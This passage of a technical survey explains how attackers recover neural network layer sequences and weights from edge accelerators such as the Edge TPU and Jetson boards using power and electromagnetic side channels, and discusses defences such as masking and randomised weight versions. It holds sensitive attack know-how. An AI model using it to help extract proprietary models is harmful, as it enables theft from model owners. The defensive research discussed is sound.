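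According to a guide from the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, if a network contains an operation the Edge TPU doesn't support, the host runs that operation and all later ones, even those the Edge TPU supports. A trace of the accelerator alone would then stop partway through the network.

A power trace records the work a chip does, so it reveals the compiled operations more directly than the designer's layers.

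### Merged operations

The digit reader's convolution produces 5,408 numbers. If the chip ran the convolution, normalisation and ReLU separately, it would write all of them to memory, then read them back and write the updated values for each of the next two steps. Compilers avoid these extra reads and writes by merging the steps. *TVM* (2018), which describes a compiler for neural networks, defines merging as combining several operations into one without saving the intermediate results in memory.

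*Fused Depthwise Tiling for Memory Optimization in TinyML Deep Neural Network Inference* (2023) explains that in a merged convolution, the chip adds the bias and applies the activation function while it calculates each output value. Three separate operations would appear in a trace as three stretches, each covering all 5,408 values, while the merged operation appears as a single stretch.

The compiler can remove the normalisation altogether. After training, normalisation applies the same fixed formula to every output of a filter. If that formula is (y − 4)/2, where y is the filter's output, the compiler can halve the filter's weights and add a bias of −2, because (y − 4)/2 = y/2 − 2. The chip then does no extra work. A network trained without normalisation that happened to learn those halved weights and that bias would compile to the same network, so no trace could distinguish the two designs.

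The recovered design lacks a layer that helped with training. This makes no difference to an attacker who only wants a working copy, since the original and recovered designs give the same answers, but it could matter to a competitor who wants to retrain the design on new data.

Kurian and colleagues left normalisation out of their templates because the Edge TPU doesn't support it as a separate operation. The chip also doesn't support the hard-swish activation function, and the compiled networks appeared to use ReLU6 instead, a version of ReLU that caps outputs at 6. TPUXtract's 99.91% accuracy therefore measures how well it recovered networks already adapted to the chip, and these may differ from the original designs.

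An attacker should expect merged operations on most devices. *DNNFusion* (2021) lists TensorFlow Lite, TVM, MNN and PyTorch Mobile among the tools that merge them. Developers have good reason to leave merging on, since *NeurObfuscator* (2021) shows that a convolution, an addition and a ReLU take significantly longer as three operations than as one.

A single layer can also turn into different operations at different times. In *DeepSniffer*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2020) found that a graphics processor's software used different methods to compute convolutions in different networks, and even within the same network. They concluded that even the number of layers was hard to work out from the programs the processor ran.

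### Measuring errors in a sequence

Researchers usually score a recovered sequence by its edit distance from the true one. This is the smallest number of changes that would correct it, where a change means adding an item, removing one or replacing one with another. For example:

| True sequence | Recovered sequence | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Convolution | |
| ReLU | (missing) | Add ReLU |
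| Convolution | Convolution | |
| ReLU | ReLU | |
| Max pooling | Average pooling | Replace with max pooling |
| Fully connected | Fully connected | |
| ReLU | ReLU | |
| Fully connected | Fully connected | |

The edit distance is 2. Comparing the sequences position by position would be misleading because the missing ReLU moves every later item up one place, so only the first item would match.

To compare networks of different lengths, researchers divide by the length of the true sequence:

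error rate = L(s′, s) / |s|

Here s is the true sequence, s′ is the recovered one, L is the edit distance between them and |s| is the number of items in s. The example has an error rate of 2/8 = 0.25.

The error rate weights all mistakes equally, so a missing ReLU counts as much as a missing convolution. It also depends on how the researchers define an item. Yan and colleagues used 12 labels for convolutions of different sizes but only one for all fully connected layers, so their method could get the width of every fully connected layer wrong and still have an error rate of zero.

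Kurian and colleagues counted errors in individual settings and list an error rate of 0.324 for MobileNet V2. This figure must be a percentage, because they made one mistake in 308 settings, which is a rate of about 0.003.

In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) tested whether edit distance reflects how well a copy works. They randomly altered steps in AlexNet, an image classifier, and trained the altered versions. Accuracy fell as the edit distance grew, which supports the measure, but they tested only a few variants of one network.

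### Sequences recovered from an edge accelerator

Yan and colleagues tried to recover the whole sequence of layers in a network running on NVDLA. Like Meyers, they assumed that the attacker shares an FPGA with the target and measures the target's power use from inside the chip. They generated 160 random networks of 2 to 16 layers and trained a classifier to turn a single power trace into a list of layers.

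The paper's abstract puts the error rate below 1%, but the lowest rates in the tests were 2% when the networks processed handwritten digits and 15%, or about one mistake in every seven layers, when they processed small colour photographs.

The training and test traces came from the same 160 networks, so the classifier could have learned to recognise each network and recall its layers. That would be closer to identifying a known model than to reading the layer sequence of an unfamiliar one. Testing the classifier on networks left out of training would show whether it can do the latter.

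Yan and colleagues also found that the parts of the trace the classifier relied on most usually came very early. They suggest that the leak may occur when the host sends the layer settings to the accelerator. If so, the classifier relied partly on signals from the host's calls rather than from the computation. But NVDLA receives each layer's settings while it is still running the previous layer, so these transfers should be spread through the run. The classifier could also have relied on the start of the trace because it recognised familiar networks from their first layers.

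### Sequences recovered from larger graphics processors

Maia and colleagues' results show that the problem is much easier when the software doesn't merge operations. They recorded the magnetic field around a graphics card's power cable. Each step of the network ran as a separate program, and the signal dropped sharply between steps while the processor synchronised. Convolution, normalisation and ReLU therefore appeared as three separate stretches of the signal, and the compiled sequence of operations closely matched the designer's.

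On an Nvidia Titan V, the method recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks. The error rate averaged 0.118 across all 64, so it must have averaged about 0.31 across the other 24. When the method didn't recover a sequence exactly, it tended to get it substantially wrong.

Most of the errors involved brief or rare steps. The classifier labelled 96.8% of the signal correctly, but convolutions made up about three quarters of the signal, and only recurrent layers were easier to recognise. The classifier did much worse on average pooling and on activation functions such as sigmoid.

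This method would be hard to transfer to the Edge TPU. Kurian and colleagues report that the Edge TPU accepts only one image at a time, but Maia and colleagues needed a large batch to keep the processor busy enough for each step to produce a steady signal. They suggest limiting the input to a single image as a defence.

### Sequences recovered from optimised networks

Merging operations removes the boundaries that Maia and colleagues relied on. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report in *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* that earlier methods failed on networks whose operations the TVM compiler had merged. They developed a method for such networks and tested it on traces from graphics processors.

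The method has two stages. The first learns how TVM merges operations, both within a layer and across layers, and predicts which operations a trace contains. The second learns which operations tend to come from which layers, and uses this to predict the designer's sequence. Sun and colleagues report that it outperformed the best existing methods, and that it was the first to work on both convolutional and recurrent networks. (Recurrent networks process a sequence one item at a time.)

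This is evidence that merging doesn't by itself hide the layers from an attacker who can study the compiler. But what the first stage learns is specific to TVM. An attacker targeting an Edge TPU would have to learn how Google's compiler behaves, and its internals are not public. Sun and colleagues' results don't show how well that would work.

Recovering layers from operations also depends on knowing how people design networks. When Hu, Liang and colleagues tried to identify each program on a graphics processor only from its own timing and memory traffic, they got about 30% wrong on average, and more than half wrong in deeper networks. They therefore also considered which layers usually follow one another. For example, a fully connected layer seldom comes straight after a convolution. This knowledge can correct a doubtful reading of an ordinary network, but it could also lead an attacker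 to reject an accurate reading of an unusual layer.

### Why the order doesn't determine the connections

In the digit reader, each layer takes the output of the layer before it, so anyone who knows the order of the layers also knows the connections. Many larger networks have branches that later rejoin. An addition layer joins two branches by adding their outputs number by number, and a concatenation layer joins them by placing one output after the other.

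Suppose a network has four layers followed by an addition. The addition takes one input from layer 4 and the other from an earlier layer. If the outputs of layers 1 and 3 are the same size, the chip does the same number of additions whichever one it uses, and it runs the same operations in the same order:

- layer 1, layer 2, layer 3, layer 4, addition (of layers 1 and 4)
- layer 1, layer 2, layer 3, layer 4, addition (of layers 3 and 4)

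Kurian and colleagues recorded traces from networks in which an addition took one input from layer 4 and the other from either layer 1 or layer 3. An attacker could recognise the addition by its pattern and could tell that layer 4 fed it, because that layer ran immediately before. But the traces looked the same for both sources of the other input. The same was true of concatenation.

The number of possible networks grows quickly with the number of joins. If a network has ten additions, and each could take its second input from any of three layers, then 3¹⁰ = 59,049 networks share the same sequence of operations.

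The sizes of the layers rule out some of these possibilities. Both inputs to an addition must be the same size, so an attacker who knows the layer settings can discard any earlier layer whose output is the wrong size. A concatenation's output has as many channels as its inputs combined, so the size of the next layer's input could also help. Neither method helps when several earlier layers have outputs of the same size, as in the example above.

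Kurian and colleagues found a way to test which layers feed an addition, but it requires the attacker to set chosen weights in the target network to zero. They left how an attacker could do this outside the scope of their study. This is a much stronger assumption than being able to measure the chip, because the owner of a smart camera that offers no access to its network may be unable to change the weights. The test also failed for concatenation, which only puts existing numbers together, because setting the weights to zero made no difference to the trace.

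This is why TPUXtract's accuracy figure assumes that the attacker guessed the connections correctly. Kurian and colleagues found that a wrong guess didn't affect the recovery of the next layer, because that layer's trace looked the same either way. One mistake therefore doesn't cause others, but the attacker also can't detect it from the later layers.

Maia and colleagues found the same limit on graphics processors. They added steps to a network and discarded the results, so the output did not change. Their classifier still labelled every step correctly, but their reconstruction was wrong because it treated the added steps as part of the main path. Their method assumes that a network has no complicated branches.

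Other side channels can reveal the connections between layers. Hu, Liang and colleagues argue that the amount and timing of memory traffic are enough only for networks without branches. If an attacker also has the memory addresses, they can see that one layer reads from a location where an earlier layer wrote, which shows that the two are connected. To get the addresses, the attacker would have to monitor the connection between the processor and its memory, and an edge accelerator may keep much of this data on the chip. Hu, Liang and colleagues used the processor's own performance counters in place of some of the measurements an attacker would make.

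The network's designer may not have chosen the order in which a chip runs the operations. When two branches don't depend on each other, the chip can run either one first, and some proposed defences would vary the order from run to run.

In RSA's square-and-multiply, the order of the operations can reveal the whole private key. The algorithm is public and has no branches to reconnect, so an attacker needs only the order. For a neural network without branches, the order and the layer settings together give the whole structure, but if the network has branches, the source of some inputs remains unknown.

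## Why differential analysis works less well on networks than on ciphers

Researchers have recovered layers from edge accelerators by reading power traces by eye, training classifiers on them or comparing them with templates. None of them found the layers with differential power analysis (DPA), the method that made power analysis such a threat to ciphers. Researchers have mostly used DPA on networks to look for weights. On real chips, it has recovered weights only from small or very simple networks, or from the first layers of larger ones.

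### Why DPA rarely finds structure

DPA tests each guess by predicting a number inside a known algorithm. When the secret is a network's structure, the algorithm itself is unknown.

Suppose an attacker guesses that the digit reader's first layer has 3 × 3 filters. To test this with DPA, they have to predict a number that the chip computes, such as a filter's output at the top left corner of the image. That output is the sum of nine pixels, each multiplied by its own unknown weight. With 256 possible values for each weight, there are 256⁹, or about 4.7 × 10²¹, possible sets of weights for this one guess. Predicting only the first product would involve just one unknown weight, but it wouldn't test the filter's size, because a 5 × 5 filter could start with the same product.

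In Horváth and colleagues' survey, every study that tried to recover weights used DPA, but none of the 12 that tried to recover structure alone did. The closest to an exception is Batina and colleagues' use of correlation to group nodes into layers, which worked only because they had already recovered the weights of earlier nodes.

### Two uses of the same coefficient

TPUXtract and CPA both rank guesses by Pearson's correlation coefficient, but they apply it to different things.

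| | CPA | Template comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker guesses | Part of a key, or a weight | The settings of a layer |
| Each guess provides | A calculated prediction for every trace | A recorded trace |
| The coefficient compares | Predictions and readings at one moment, across many traces | Two traces, moment by moment |
| The attacker needs variation in | The inputs | The chip's activity during the run |

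Suppose the target's trace has readings of 10, 30, 30 and 10 at four successive moments. A template with readings of 12, 32, 32 and 12 has the same shape, so the correlation is 1. A template in which the burst of activity ends sooner, with readings of 12, 32, 12 and 12, has a correlation of about 0.58. The attacker doesn't have to predict what the chip was calculating at any of those moments, and so needs neither the weights nor a leakage model.

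A wrong template for a network layer can keep a high correlation however many traces the attacker collects. In correlation power analysis of a cipher, by contrast, extra traces push the correlations of most wrong guesses towards zero. Averaging more traces of a layer removes noise, but two fully connected layers with 963 and 965 nodes behave almost identically even without noise.

### Kernel size in binarised networks

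According to Horváth and colleagues, two studies found the size of square kernels in binarised networks by running a t-test on varying inputs. Each weight in a binarised network can take only two values, usually +1 and −1. The first study was by Regazzoni and colleagues (2020), and the second was *Extraction of Binarized Neural Network Architecture and Secret Parameters Using Side-Channel Information* by Ito, Homma and colleagues (2021). Ito, Homma and colleagues also identified the layers of a binarised network on an FPGA from a single electromagnetic trace and showed how an attacker could recover its weights.

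A t-test can compare power traces recorded with different inputs, without any guess about the weights. It shows when the chip's power use depends on the input. This probably reveals kernel size, because the size determines how often a layer uses each pixel. With a stride of 1, a 3 × 3 filter covers most pixels nine times and a 5 × 5 filter 25 times.

The method is closer to leakage detection than to DPA, since the attacker doesn't predict any intermediate value. It also had few possibilities to distinguish, because these studies, according to the survey, considered only convolutional and pooling layers and square kernels. On a chip that computes many filter positions at once, a pixel's separate uses would overlap in time, so the test might reveal much less.

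### Treating weights as a key

Weights look like a better target for DPA. Like a cipher key, they stay the same while the inputs change, and an attacker who knows the network's structure also knows how the chip uses them. Qaiss and colleagues tested how far this similarity holds by simulating CPA on complete, trained networks.

The simulated attacker has better conditions than any real attacker would have. It knows the network's structure and sees the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance of every running total, without noise. Any remaining difficulty must therefore come from the network's arithmetic or from the limits of bit-counting. Under the same conditions, an attacker can recover a complete AES key from fewer than ten traces.

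The main target was a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten categories with 84.45% accuracy. It has six convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and about 550,000 weights, stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers. Even with 150,000 traces, the attack recovered the first layer easily but left errors in the weights of several deeper layers.

### Each weight depends on earlier ones

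An attacker can find the 16 bytes of an AES key in any order, and a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. Weights aren't independent. In the earlier example, a running total of 178 became 217 when the chip added 13 × 3. To predict 217, an attacker must know the 178, which depends on every earlier weight in the sum. In the digit reader, the last weight of an output node comes after 1,351 others, and the inputs to that node depend on the weights of the convolutional layer.

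Horváth and colleagues expected mistakes to build up as an attacker worked through a network. To estimate the damage, they added random errors to the weights of trained networks. MobileNet's accuracy stayed above 77.8% only when the correlation between its altered and original weights was above 0.9994. The best published recoveries at the time reached a correlation of about 0.9975. Deeper versions of ResNet were more sensitive to errors than shallower ones, but depth wasn't the only factor, since the 121-layer DenseNet tolerated larger errors than the 27-layer MobileNet.

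To follow individual errors through the calculation, Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight in a filter by the smallest possible amount and compared the later running totals with the originals. More than 80% of the totals matched the originals again within a few additions. ReLU also removes some errors, because it turns both a correct negative number and a slightly wrong one into zero.

This limits the damage from a small mistake, but it also makes the mistake hard to find. In Chari and colleagues' attack on RC4, a wrong key byte disturbed more and more of the later computation, so the attacker could soon reject it, but a slightly wrong weight often has no noticeable effect. Qaiss and colleagues therefore doubt that revising earlier guesses would help much.

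### Similar weights predict similar power use

In a cipher, a small change in the key or the data quickly spreads to many other bits, a property called diffusion. In AES, the S-box starts this process. A neural network's weighted sum contains only multiplications and additions, which spread changes much less.

Under the Hamming weight model, some different weights even give the same predicted power use for every input. Suppose the first input in a sum is 13. A weight of 3 gives a product of 39, which is 100111 in binary, and a weight of 6 gives 78, which is 1001110. Doubling a binary number adds a 0 at the end, so both products contain four 1s. The same happens with every other positive input, so an attacker could not tell 3 from 6 at this step, however many traces they collected.

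The problem is worst for the first weight in a sum. For a later weight, the chip adds the product to an existing total, so two possible products with the same number of 1s usually give totals with different numbers of 1s. If the total is 178, adding 39 gives 217, which contains five 1s, while adding 78 gives 256, which contains only one.

Floating-point numbers have a similar problem, because they store a number's scale separately from its digits. Qaiss and colleagues compared correct first weights with their closest rivals that had the same digits but a different scale. In at least 98% of cases, the Hamming weights of the two products differed by 0 or 1. An attacker with noise-free measurements could still use the small variation between 0 and 1, but noise would make this very difficult.

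The sign of a weight can also be ambiguous. If every input is positive, as can happen after a ReLU, changing a weight from w to −w changes the sign of every product. In floating point, this flips only the sign bit, so the Hamming weight of the first product changes by exactly 1 in every trace. A constant difference doesn't affect correlation, so w and −w fit the traces equally well. Inputs of zero could in principle distinguish them, but the researchers found that the two sets of predictions still had a correlation above 0.998.

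Such errors sharply reduced the copied network's accuracy when the researchers increased the number of traces from 5,000 to 6,000. The attack had reversed the signs of the weights leading to one of the ten outputs, so the copy consistently got that category wrong.

### The data become less varied

Correlation power analysis (CPA) needs varied inputs. A cipher keeps producing varied data because its output is meant to look random, but a classifier reduces variation. For example, a classifier that reads handwritten digits reduces 784 grey values to ten scores, and all well-written sevens should produce similar scores.

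In the deeper layers of a trained network, many inputs take only a few values, and many are zero. If an input is zero in every trace, multiplying it by any weight gives zero, so the attacker can't learn that weight.

In Qaiss and colleagues' simulation of VGG-11, a common image classifier with 11 layers of weights, deeper layers took more traces to recover. About 500 traces were enough to recover the second layer approximately, but the third needed 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. AES does not have this problem because the attacker can find all 16 key bytes in the first round, without working through the later ones.

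Many earlier experiments used networks with random weights, which behave differently from trained ones. In tests with two kinds of random weights and 10,000 traces, the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth convolutional layer onwards. The values in one network grew past the largest number the format could hold, while those in the other shrank towards zero. The attack got much further into the trained network, so results on random weights are a poor guide to how an attack would do on a real product.

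### Rounding hides small differences

A 16-bit floating-point number has only ten bits for its fractional digits, so the gaps between the numbers it can represent widen as the numbers get larger. Just above 1, the gap is about 0.001. Between 8 and 16, it is 0.0078125, and the chip rounds every result to the nearest available number. If a running total is 8, adding a small product has these effects:

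| Product added | Exact total | Stored total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 8.003 | 8 |
| 0.010 | 8.010 | 8.0078125 |
| 0.011 | 8.011 | 8.0078125 |
| 0.012 | 8.012 | 8.015625 |

Suppose the input is 1 and the attacker wants to know whether the weight is 0.010 or 0.011. Both weights give a stored total of 8.0078125, so even a perfect measurement couldn't separate them. The roughly 130 other weights that the format can represent between these two also give that total.

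Two weights that produce the same stored total for one input may produce different totals for another. For weights of 0.01 and 0.011, an input of 1.1 gives products of 0.011 and 0.0121. When added to a running total of 8 and rounded, these give stored totals of 8.0078125 and 8.015625. More traces therefore help, but the closer two weights are, the fewer inputs can distinguish them.

Qaiss and colleagues measured how often a weight and its nearest neighbour gave identical results. The products were the same for about a quarter of inputs. After the chip had added the product to the running total, the results were the same for about half of inputs at the second weight in a sum, and for nearly all inputs at the end of long sums. This happens because running totals tend to grow, and the gaps between representable values are wider for larger totals.

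AES involves no rounding. Two different key bytes always give different S-box outputs for the same plaintext byte, so a single exact measurement of the output would identify the key byte.

### Exact and approximate copies

A cipher key with one wrong bit is useless, but a network with thousands of slightly wrong weights may still work. Qaiss and colleagues therefore also counted the traces needed for a copy that was as accurate as the original. These are their noise-free results:

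| Target | Layers | Secret values | Goal | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Not applicable | 16 key bytes | Exact key | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 weights | Every weight exactly | 150,000 not enough |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 weights | Original accuracy | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million weights | Original accuracy | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million weights | Original accuracy | 200,000 not enough |

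The number of traces an attack needs seems to depend much more on a network's depth than on its number of weights. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, but ResNet-18 has almost twice as many layers and needed more than ten times as many traces. An attacker can use the same traces for every weight in a layer, so extra weights mainly add computing time. That time can still be expensive. The unsuccessful ResNet-18 run took about 2,400 hours of GPU time, which the researchers estimate cost more than $5,000.

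The figures in the table come from the Hamming distance model. With the Hamming weight model, the small classifier needed 20,000 traces instead of 5,000. The successful VGG-11 attack used the researchers' own refinements. Without them, 40,000 traces were too few. The simulation left out the normalisation constants, which a real attacker might also have to recover.

Rounding helps explain why the copies work so well. If two weights give the same running total for almost every input, an attacker can't easily tell which is right, but the wrong one also makes almost no difference to the network. Similarly, the attack got many weights wrong in VGG-11's second-to-last layer because their inputs were always zero, which also meant those weights had no effect on the output. The random errors in Horváth and colleagues' experiment affected important and unimportant weights alike, which may be why they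 did more damage.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that two networks behave alike. If two classifiers are each right 90% of the time but make mistakes on different pictures, they could disagree on 20% of all pictures. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore distinguish accuracy from fidelity, which is the share of inputs for which the copy and the original give the same answer. They also use a stricter definition of a near-exact copy:

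Pr(|f(X) − g(X)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here f is the original, g is the copy and X is an input. If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, for example, the outputs must be within 0.01 of each other for at least 95% of inputs.

Even a perfect copy by this definition can have different weights. If someone doubles all the weights of one filter in the digit reader and halves the later weights that use its results, every final score stays the same, because doubling the inputs to ReLU and max pooling doubles their outputs. A network therefore has many equally good sets of weights, whereas an attacker on AES needs one particular key.

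Coqueret and colleagues took advantage of this freedom. They used electromagnetic traces, rather than CPA on the weights, to observe whether ReLUs were active, and combined this with mathematical methods for reconstructing networks. Assuming the attacker already knew the structure, they copied a fully connected network with 1.7 million weights at 93.2% fidelity and a shortened MobileNet at 88.4%, both on a microcontroller. An attacker may therefore be able to copy a network's behaviour through side channels even if CPA fails to find its exact weights.

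An approximate copy of a network can also help someone attack the original. Adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them, are easiest to design with a copy of the network. In Qaiss and colleagues' noise-free tests, a copy made from 5,000 traces was about as useful for this as an exact one.

### Partial recoveries from real chips

Two studies have recovered exact weights from edge graphics processors. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) targeted a version of EfficientNet, an image classifier, on two Nvidia Jetson boards. *Kraken* (2026) targeted a two-layer network on the newer board and used its Tensor Cores, specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Both studies used electromagnetic traces recorded close to the chip.

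| Study and device | Number format | Values recovered | Layers reached | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA*: Jetson Nano | 16-bit floating point | 9,564 | First two | Up to 20 million |
| *BarraCUDA*: Jetson Orin Nano | 8-bit integer | 316 | First | Up to 3 million |
| *Kraken*: Jetson Orin Nano | 8-bit integer | 288 | First | 100,000 to 300,000 on average |

These results show that an attacker can recover individual weights from fast, parallel hardware, but they don't show that one could recover a complete network. *BarraCUDA* assumed a known structure and used random weights. Collecting traces from the Jetson Nano took ten days, and finding each 16-bit weight took about six minutes. At that rate, a million weights would take more than 11 years on one machine, although several machines could share the work. The paper concludes that recovering the whole network was beyond the researchers'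 computing resources but within those of a state or a well-funded company.

*Kraken* recovered all 288 weights in the first layer, but the attacker had to choose the inputs. That is much easier in the first layer than in later ones, because the first layer receives the network's input directly. *Kraken* reports needing far fewer traces than earlier work. The saving is hard to judge from the averages, because *BarraCUDA* also needed about 300,000 traces for a typical 8-bit weight, and at most 3 million. However, Tensor Cores do more work in parallel than the circuits in the earlier study, which should make them harder to attack.

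Three researchers from these two studies later worked with Qaiss on the simulations. To predict how the attack would perform on a complete network with real measurements, Qaiss and colleagues first estimated the noise in the *BarraCUDA* traces by simulating that experiment with 12.24 million traces and adjusting the noise until the results were similar to the published ones. At that noise level, the simulated attack recovered 85.76% of the weights in the first layer and 76.39% in the second.

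That attack had two advantages. The weights were random, and the simulation gave the attacker the correct values of all earlier weights before each new one. The researchers then used a trained EfficientNet and made the attacker rely on their own earlier guesses. With the same noise and number of traces, the share of weights recovered exactly fell to 33.9% in the first layer and was 1.74% in the second.

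In a simulation where the Hamming weight of a 16-bit number can only range from 0 to 16, the estimated noise had a standard deviation of 850. Under Brier and colleagues' formula, the correct guess would have a correlation of about 0.002 for random 16-bit numbers. With 12 million traces, that is still roughly eight times the typical random error, so the correct guess would stand out from unrelated ones, but not from the many neighbouring weights in a network that give nearly identical predictions.

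The 33.9% figure depends on an indirect estimate of noise from one set of measurements. Better equipment or a different chip could produce cleaner traces. But in the simulations of the eight-layer network, even a little noise, with a standard deviation of 4, raised the number of traces needed for an accurate copy from 5,000 to about 200,000. With a standard deviation of 16, even 800,000 traces weren't enough.

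### Integer networks may be easier

Qaiss and colleagues simulated only floating-point networks, and they acknowledge that networks using integers may be easier to copy. This limitation matters for edge accelerators, many of which, like the Edge TPU, use integers.

Integers remove most of the rounding problem. The product of two 8-bit integers fits into 16 bits, and chips commonly add such products in a 32-bit register, which can hold the total exactly. There are also far fewer values to test. Each 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, while *BarraCUDA* had more than 35,000 to test for each 16-bit floating-point weight, even after limiting the range to between −5 and 5.

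A simulation in *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (Jap, Breier and colleagues, 2024) supports this. The simulated attack on an 8-bit version of GoogleNet, an image classifier with about 6.8 million weights and biases, produced a copy whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the original's. Horváth and colleagues report in their survey that the best attack on binarised networks, where each weight has only two possible values, recovered 100% of the weights.

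Jap and colleagues simulated the leakage from each product separately, an assumption that favours the attacker. A real chip may combine several products before it stores a result. In the deeper layers of the integer network in *BarraCUDA*, each running total depended on four new weights. The attacker would have to consider 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, combinations instead of 256 values, so *BarraCUDA* recovered only the first layer of that network.

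Integer networks still have the other problems: each weight depends on earlier ones, multiplication spreads changes poorly, and ReLU produces many zeros. Nobody has yet repeated Qaiss and colleagues' full set of tests with integers, so it isn't clear how much of the difficulty comes from rounding.

### Many multipliers working at once

Parallel hardware creates another difference between networks and ciphers. An AES chip may calculate 16 S-box outputs at once, but each depends on a different plaintext byte. An attacker who targets one output can therefore treat the other 15 as independent noise and average it out by collecting more traces.

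In a fully connected layer, every node receives the same inputs. A chip that computes 16 nodes at once may therefore multiply one input by 16 different weights. When an attacker tries to recover one of those weights, the power used by the other 15 multipliers varies with the same input, so it isn't independent noise. A wrong weight may match the combined power use better than any of the real weights do, and collecting more traces doesn't correct this.

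Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, measured how many multiplication units can run in parallel before correlation power analysis (CPA) fails. In noise-free simulations with 8-bit weights and inputs, where the attacker measured only the chip's overall power use, a wrong guess ranked above the correct one at about 15 parallel units. This happened at about ten units when the attacker targeted the first multiplication in a sum.

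They described the fall in the correct guess's correlation with the formula:

ρ(n) = a × e^(−bn) + c

Here n is the number of parallel units, and a, b and c depend on the design and on which multiplication the attacker targets. For the eighth multiplication in a sum, c is about 0.39, so the correlation levels off near that value instead of falling to zero. A correlation of 0.39 could easily be enough to find a cipher key, but it isn't enough on the network because some wrong guesses score higher.

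The limit on the number of units was lower on a real FPGA than in the simulation. With eight or more units running, Brosch and colleagues couldn't recover any correct weights from 100,000 traces. Even with a single unit, the correct guess had a correlation of about 0.79 and the best wrong guess had one of about 0.77. In the simulation, the best wrong guess reached only about 0.2.

Using weights from a trained network made little difference to their results. This is consistent with Qaiss and colleagues' warning about random weights, since the trained weights came from a first layer and the largest differences appeared in deeper layers.

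The limits of 15 and eight units apply to measurements of overall power use. Measurements close to the chip can pick up a smaller part of the circuit, which is how *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken* recovered weights from graphics processors with far more than 15 units. The limits also apply only when the units share an input. In a systolic array like the Edge TPU's, different units may process different inputs at once, in which case their activity would behave more like ordinary noise, which extra traces can reduce. Brosch and colleagues point to an earlier attack on a 3 × 3 systolic array that succeeded for this reason, but an array with thousands of units would produce much more noise.

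Parallelism is a smaller obstacle to recovering layers than to recovering weights. CPA has to isolate the effect of one weight from the rest of the chip's activity, whereas a template can include the combined activity of all the multipliers. TPUXtract could therefore recover layer settings from the Edge TPU without separating individual multiplications.

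## Whether cryptographic defences protect layer structure

Designers of cryptographic chips protect keys from power analysis mainly by masking and hiding. Masking splits each secret-dependent value into random shares so that no single share reveals it. Hiding makes the chip's power use uniform, noisy or irregular in time. Cryptographers developed both methods to protect a secret key used by a public algorithm, so the methods are better suited to protecting a network's weights than its layer structure.

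Designers can apply defences at different levels. Sanjaya and colleagues place masking in the algorithm, balanced switching in the chip's logic and added noise in its electrical circuits. A company that builds a product around a finished accelerator can change the neural network but not the chip's logic or circuits.

### Masking

Suppose a chip has to multiply an input of 13 by a secret weight of 3, using single bytes, so that 256 wraps round to 0. It picks a random number, say 150, as the first share of the weight. The second share is then 109, because 150 + 109 = 259, which wraps round to 3. The chip does the multiplication separately on each share:

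| Step | First share | Second share | Sum after wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 150 | 109 | 3 |
| Multiply by 13 | 158 | 137 | 39 |
| Apply ReLU to each share | 0 | 0 | 0 (should be 39) |

The shares add up to 39, the correct product, although the chip never handled 3 or 39. In the next run, the chip picks a different random number. Each share is equally likely to be any byte, whatever the weight, so an attacker who guesses the weight can't predict the power use at any one moment. Combining readings from the moments when the chip handles each share can still reveal something about the weight, but noise makes this harder than an ordinary attack.

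Adding up products works the same way, so a chip can run a whole convolutional or fully connected layer on shares by doing the layer's multiplications twice, once for each set.

ReLU is harder because it depends on whether a number is negative. In signed bytes, 158 stands for −98 and 137 for −119, so applying ReLU to each share turns both into zero and loses the answer. The sign of the total depends on both shares, but the chip can't add them without exposing the total. It needs a circuit that works out the sign while keeping the shares apart. Max pooling has the same problem because it compares numbers. Kurian and colleagues explain in *No TPU Left Behind* that effective masking of a network requires custom circuits, so nobody can add it to an Edge TPU already on sale.

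Masking changes the numbers a layer handles, but it doesn't hide how much work the layer does. With two shares, the digit reader's convolutional layer does 97,344 multiplications instead of 48,672, and its fully connected layer does 27,040 instead of 13,520. The convolutional layer still does 3.6 times as many as the fully connected layer, and the layers still run in the same order. A masked ReLU also takes more steps than an ordinary one, which could make the boundary between two layers easier to see.

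Early work on masked networks assumed that their structure was already known. *MaskedNet* (2020), by Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, claimed to describe the first neural network hardware designed to resist power analysis. According to the summary in *TPUXtract*, by Kurian and colleagues, it dealt with the secret weights of a binarised network on an FPGA and assumed that the attacker knew the hyperparameters. Later masked designs offer formal security guarantees, but these cover the values in the computation, not the layer structure.

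### Random weights on an existing Edge TPU

*No TPU Left Behind* describes a defence that needs no change to the Edge TPU's hardware or firmware. Kurian and colleagues train several versions of each layer's weights, and each run of the network uses a randomly chosen version of each layer. Every version of one layer has to work with every version of the next. With V versions of each of L layers, there are Vᴸ possible networks. The digit reader has two layers with weights, so two versions of each would give four possible networks.

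For each small batch of training examples, the program picks one version of every layer at random and updates only those versions. A penalty for similarity keeps the versions of a layer from converging on the same weights.

The Edge TPU can't follow an instruction such as "if the random number is 2, use version 2", so the network selects a version by multiplication. Suppose three versions of a weight are 3, 7 and −2, and the random selector is 0, 1, 0. The chip computes 3 × 0 + 7 × 1 + (−2) × 0 = 7. Convolution weights can't be selected this way because the compiler requires them to be constant. The chip therefore runs the convolution with every version, in random order, and multiplies the unwanted results by zero.

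This is closer to adding noise than to masking. If one version of a layer gives a power reading of 10 for some input and the other gives 14, the average over many runs is 12, but individual readings now vary by 2 in either direction. The extra variation lowers the score in a leakage test, which compares averages for fixed and random inputs. For two versions, Kurian and colleagues derive:

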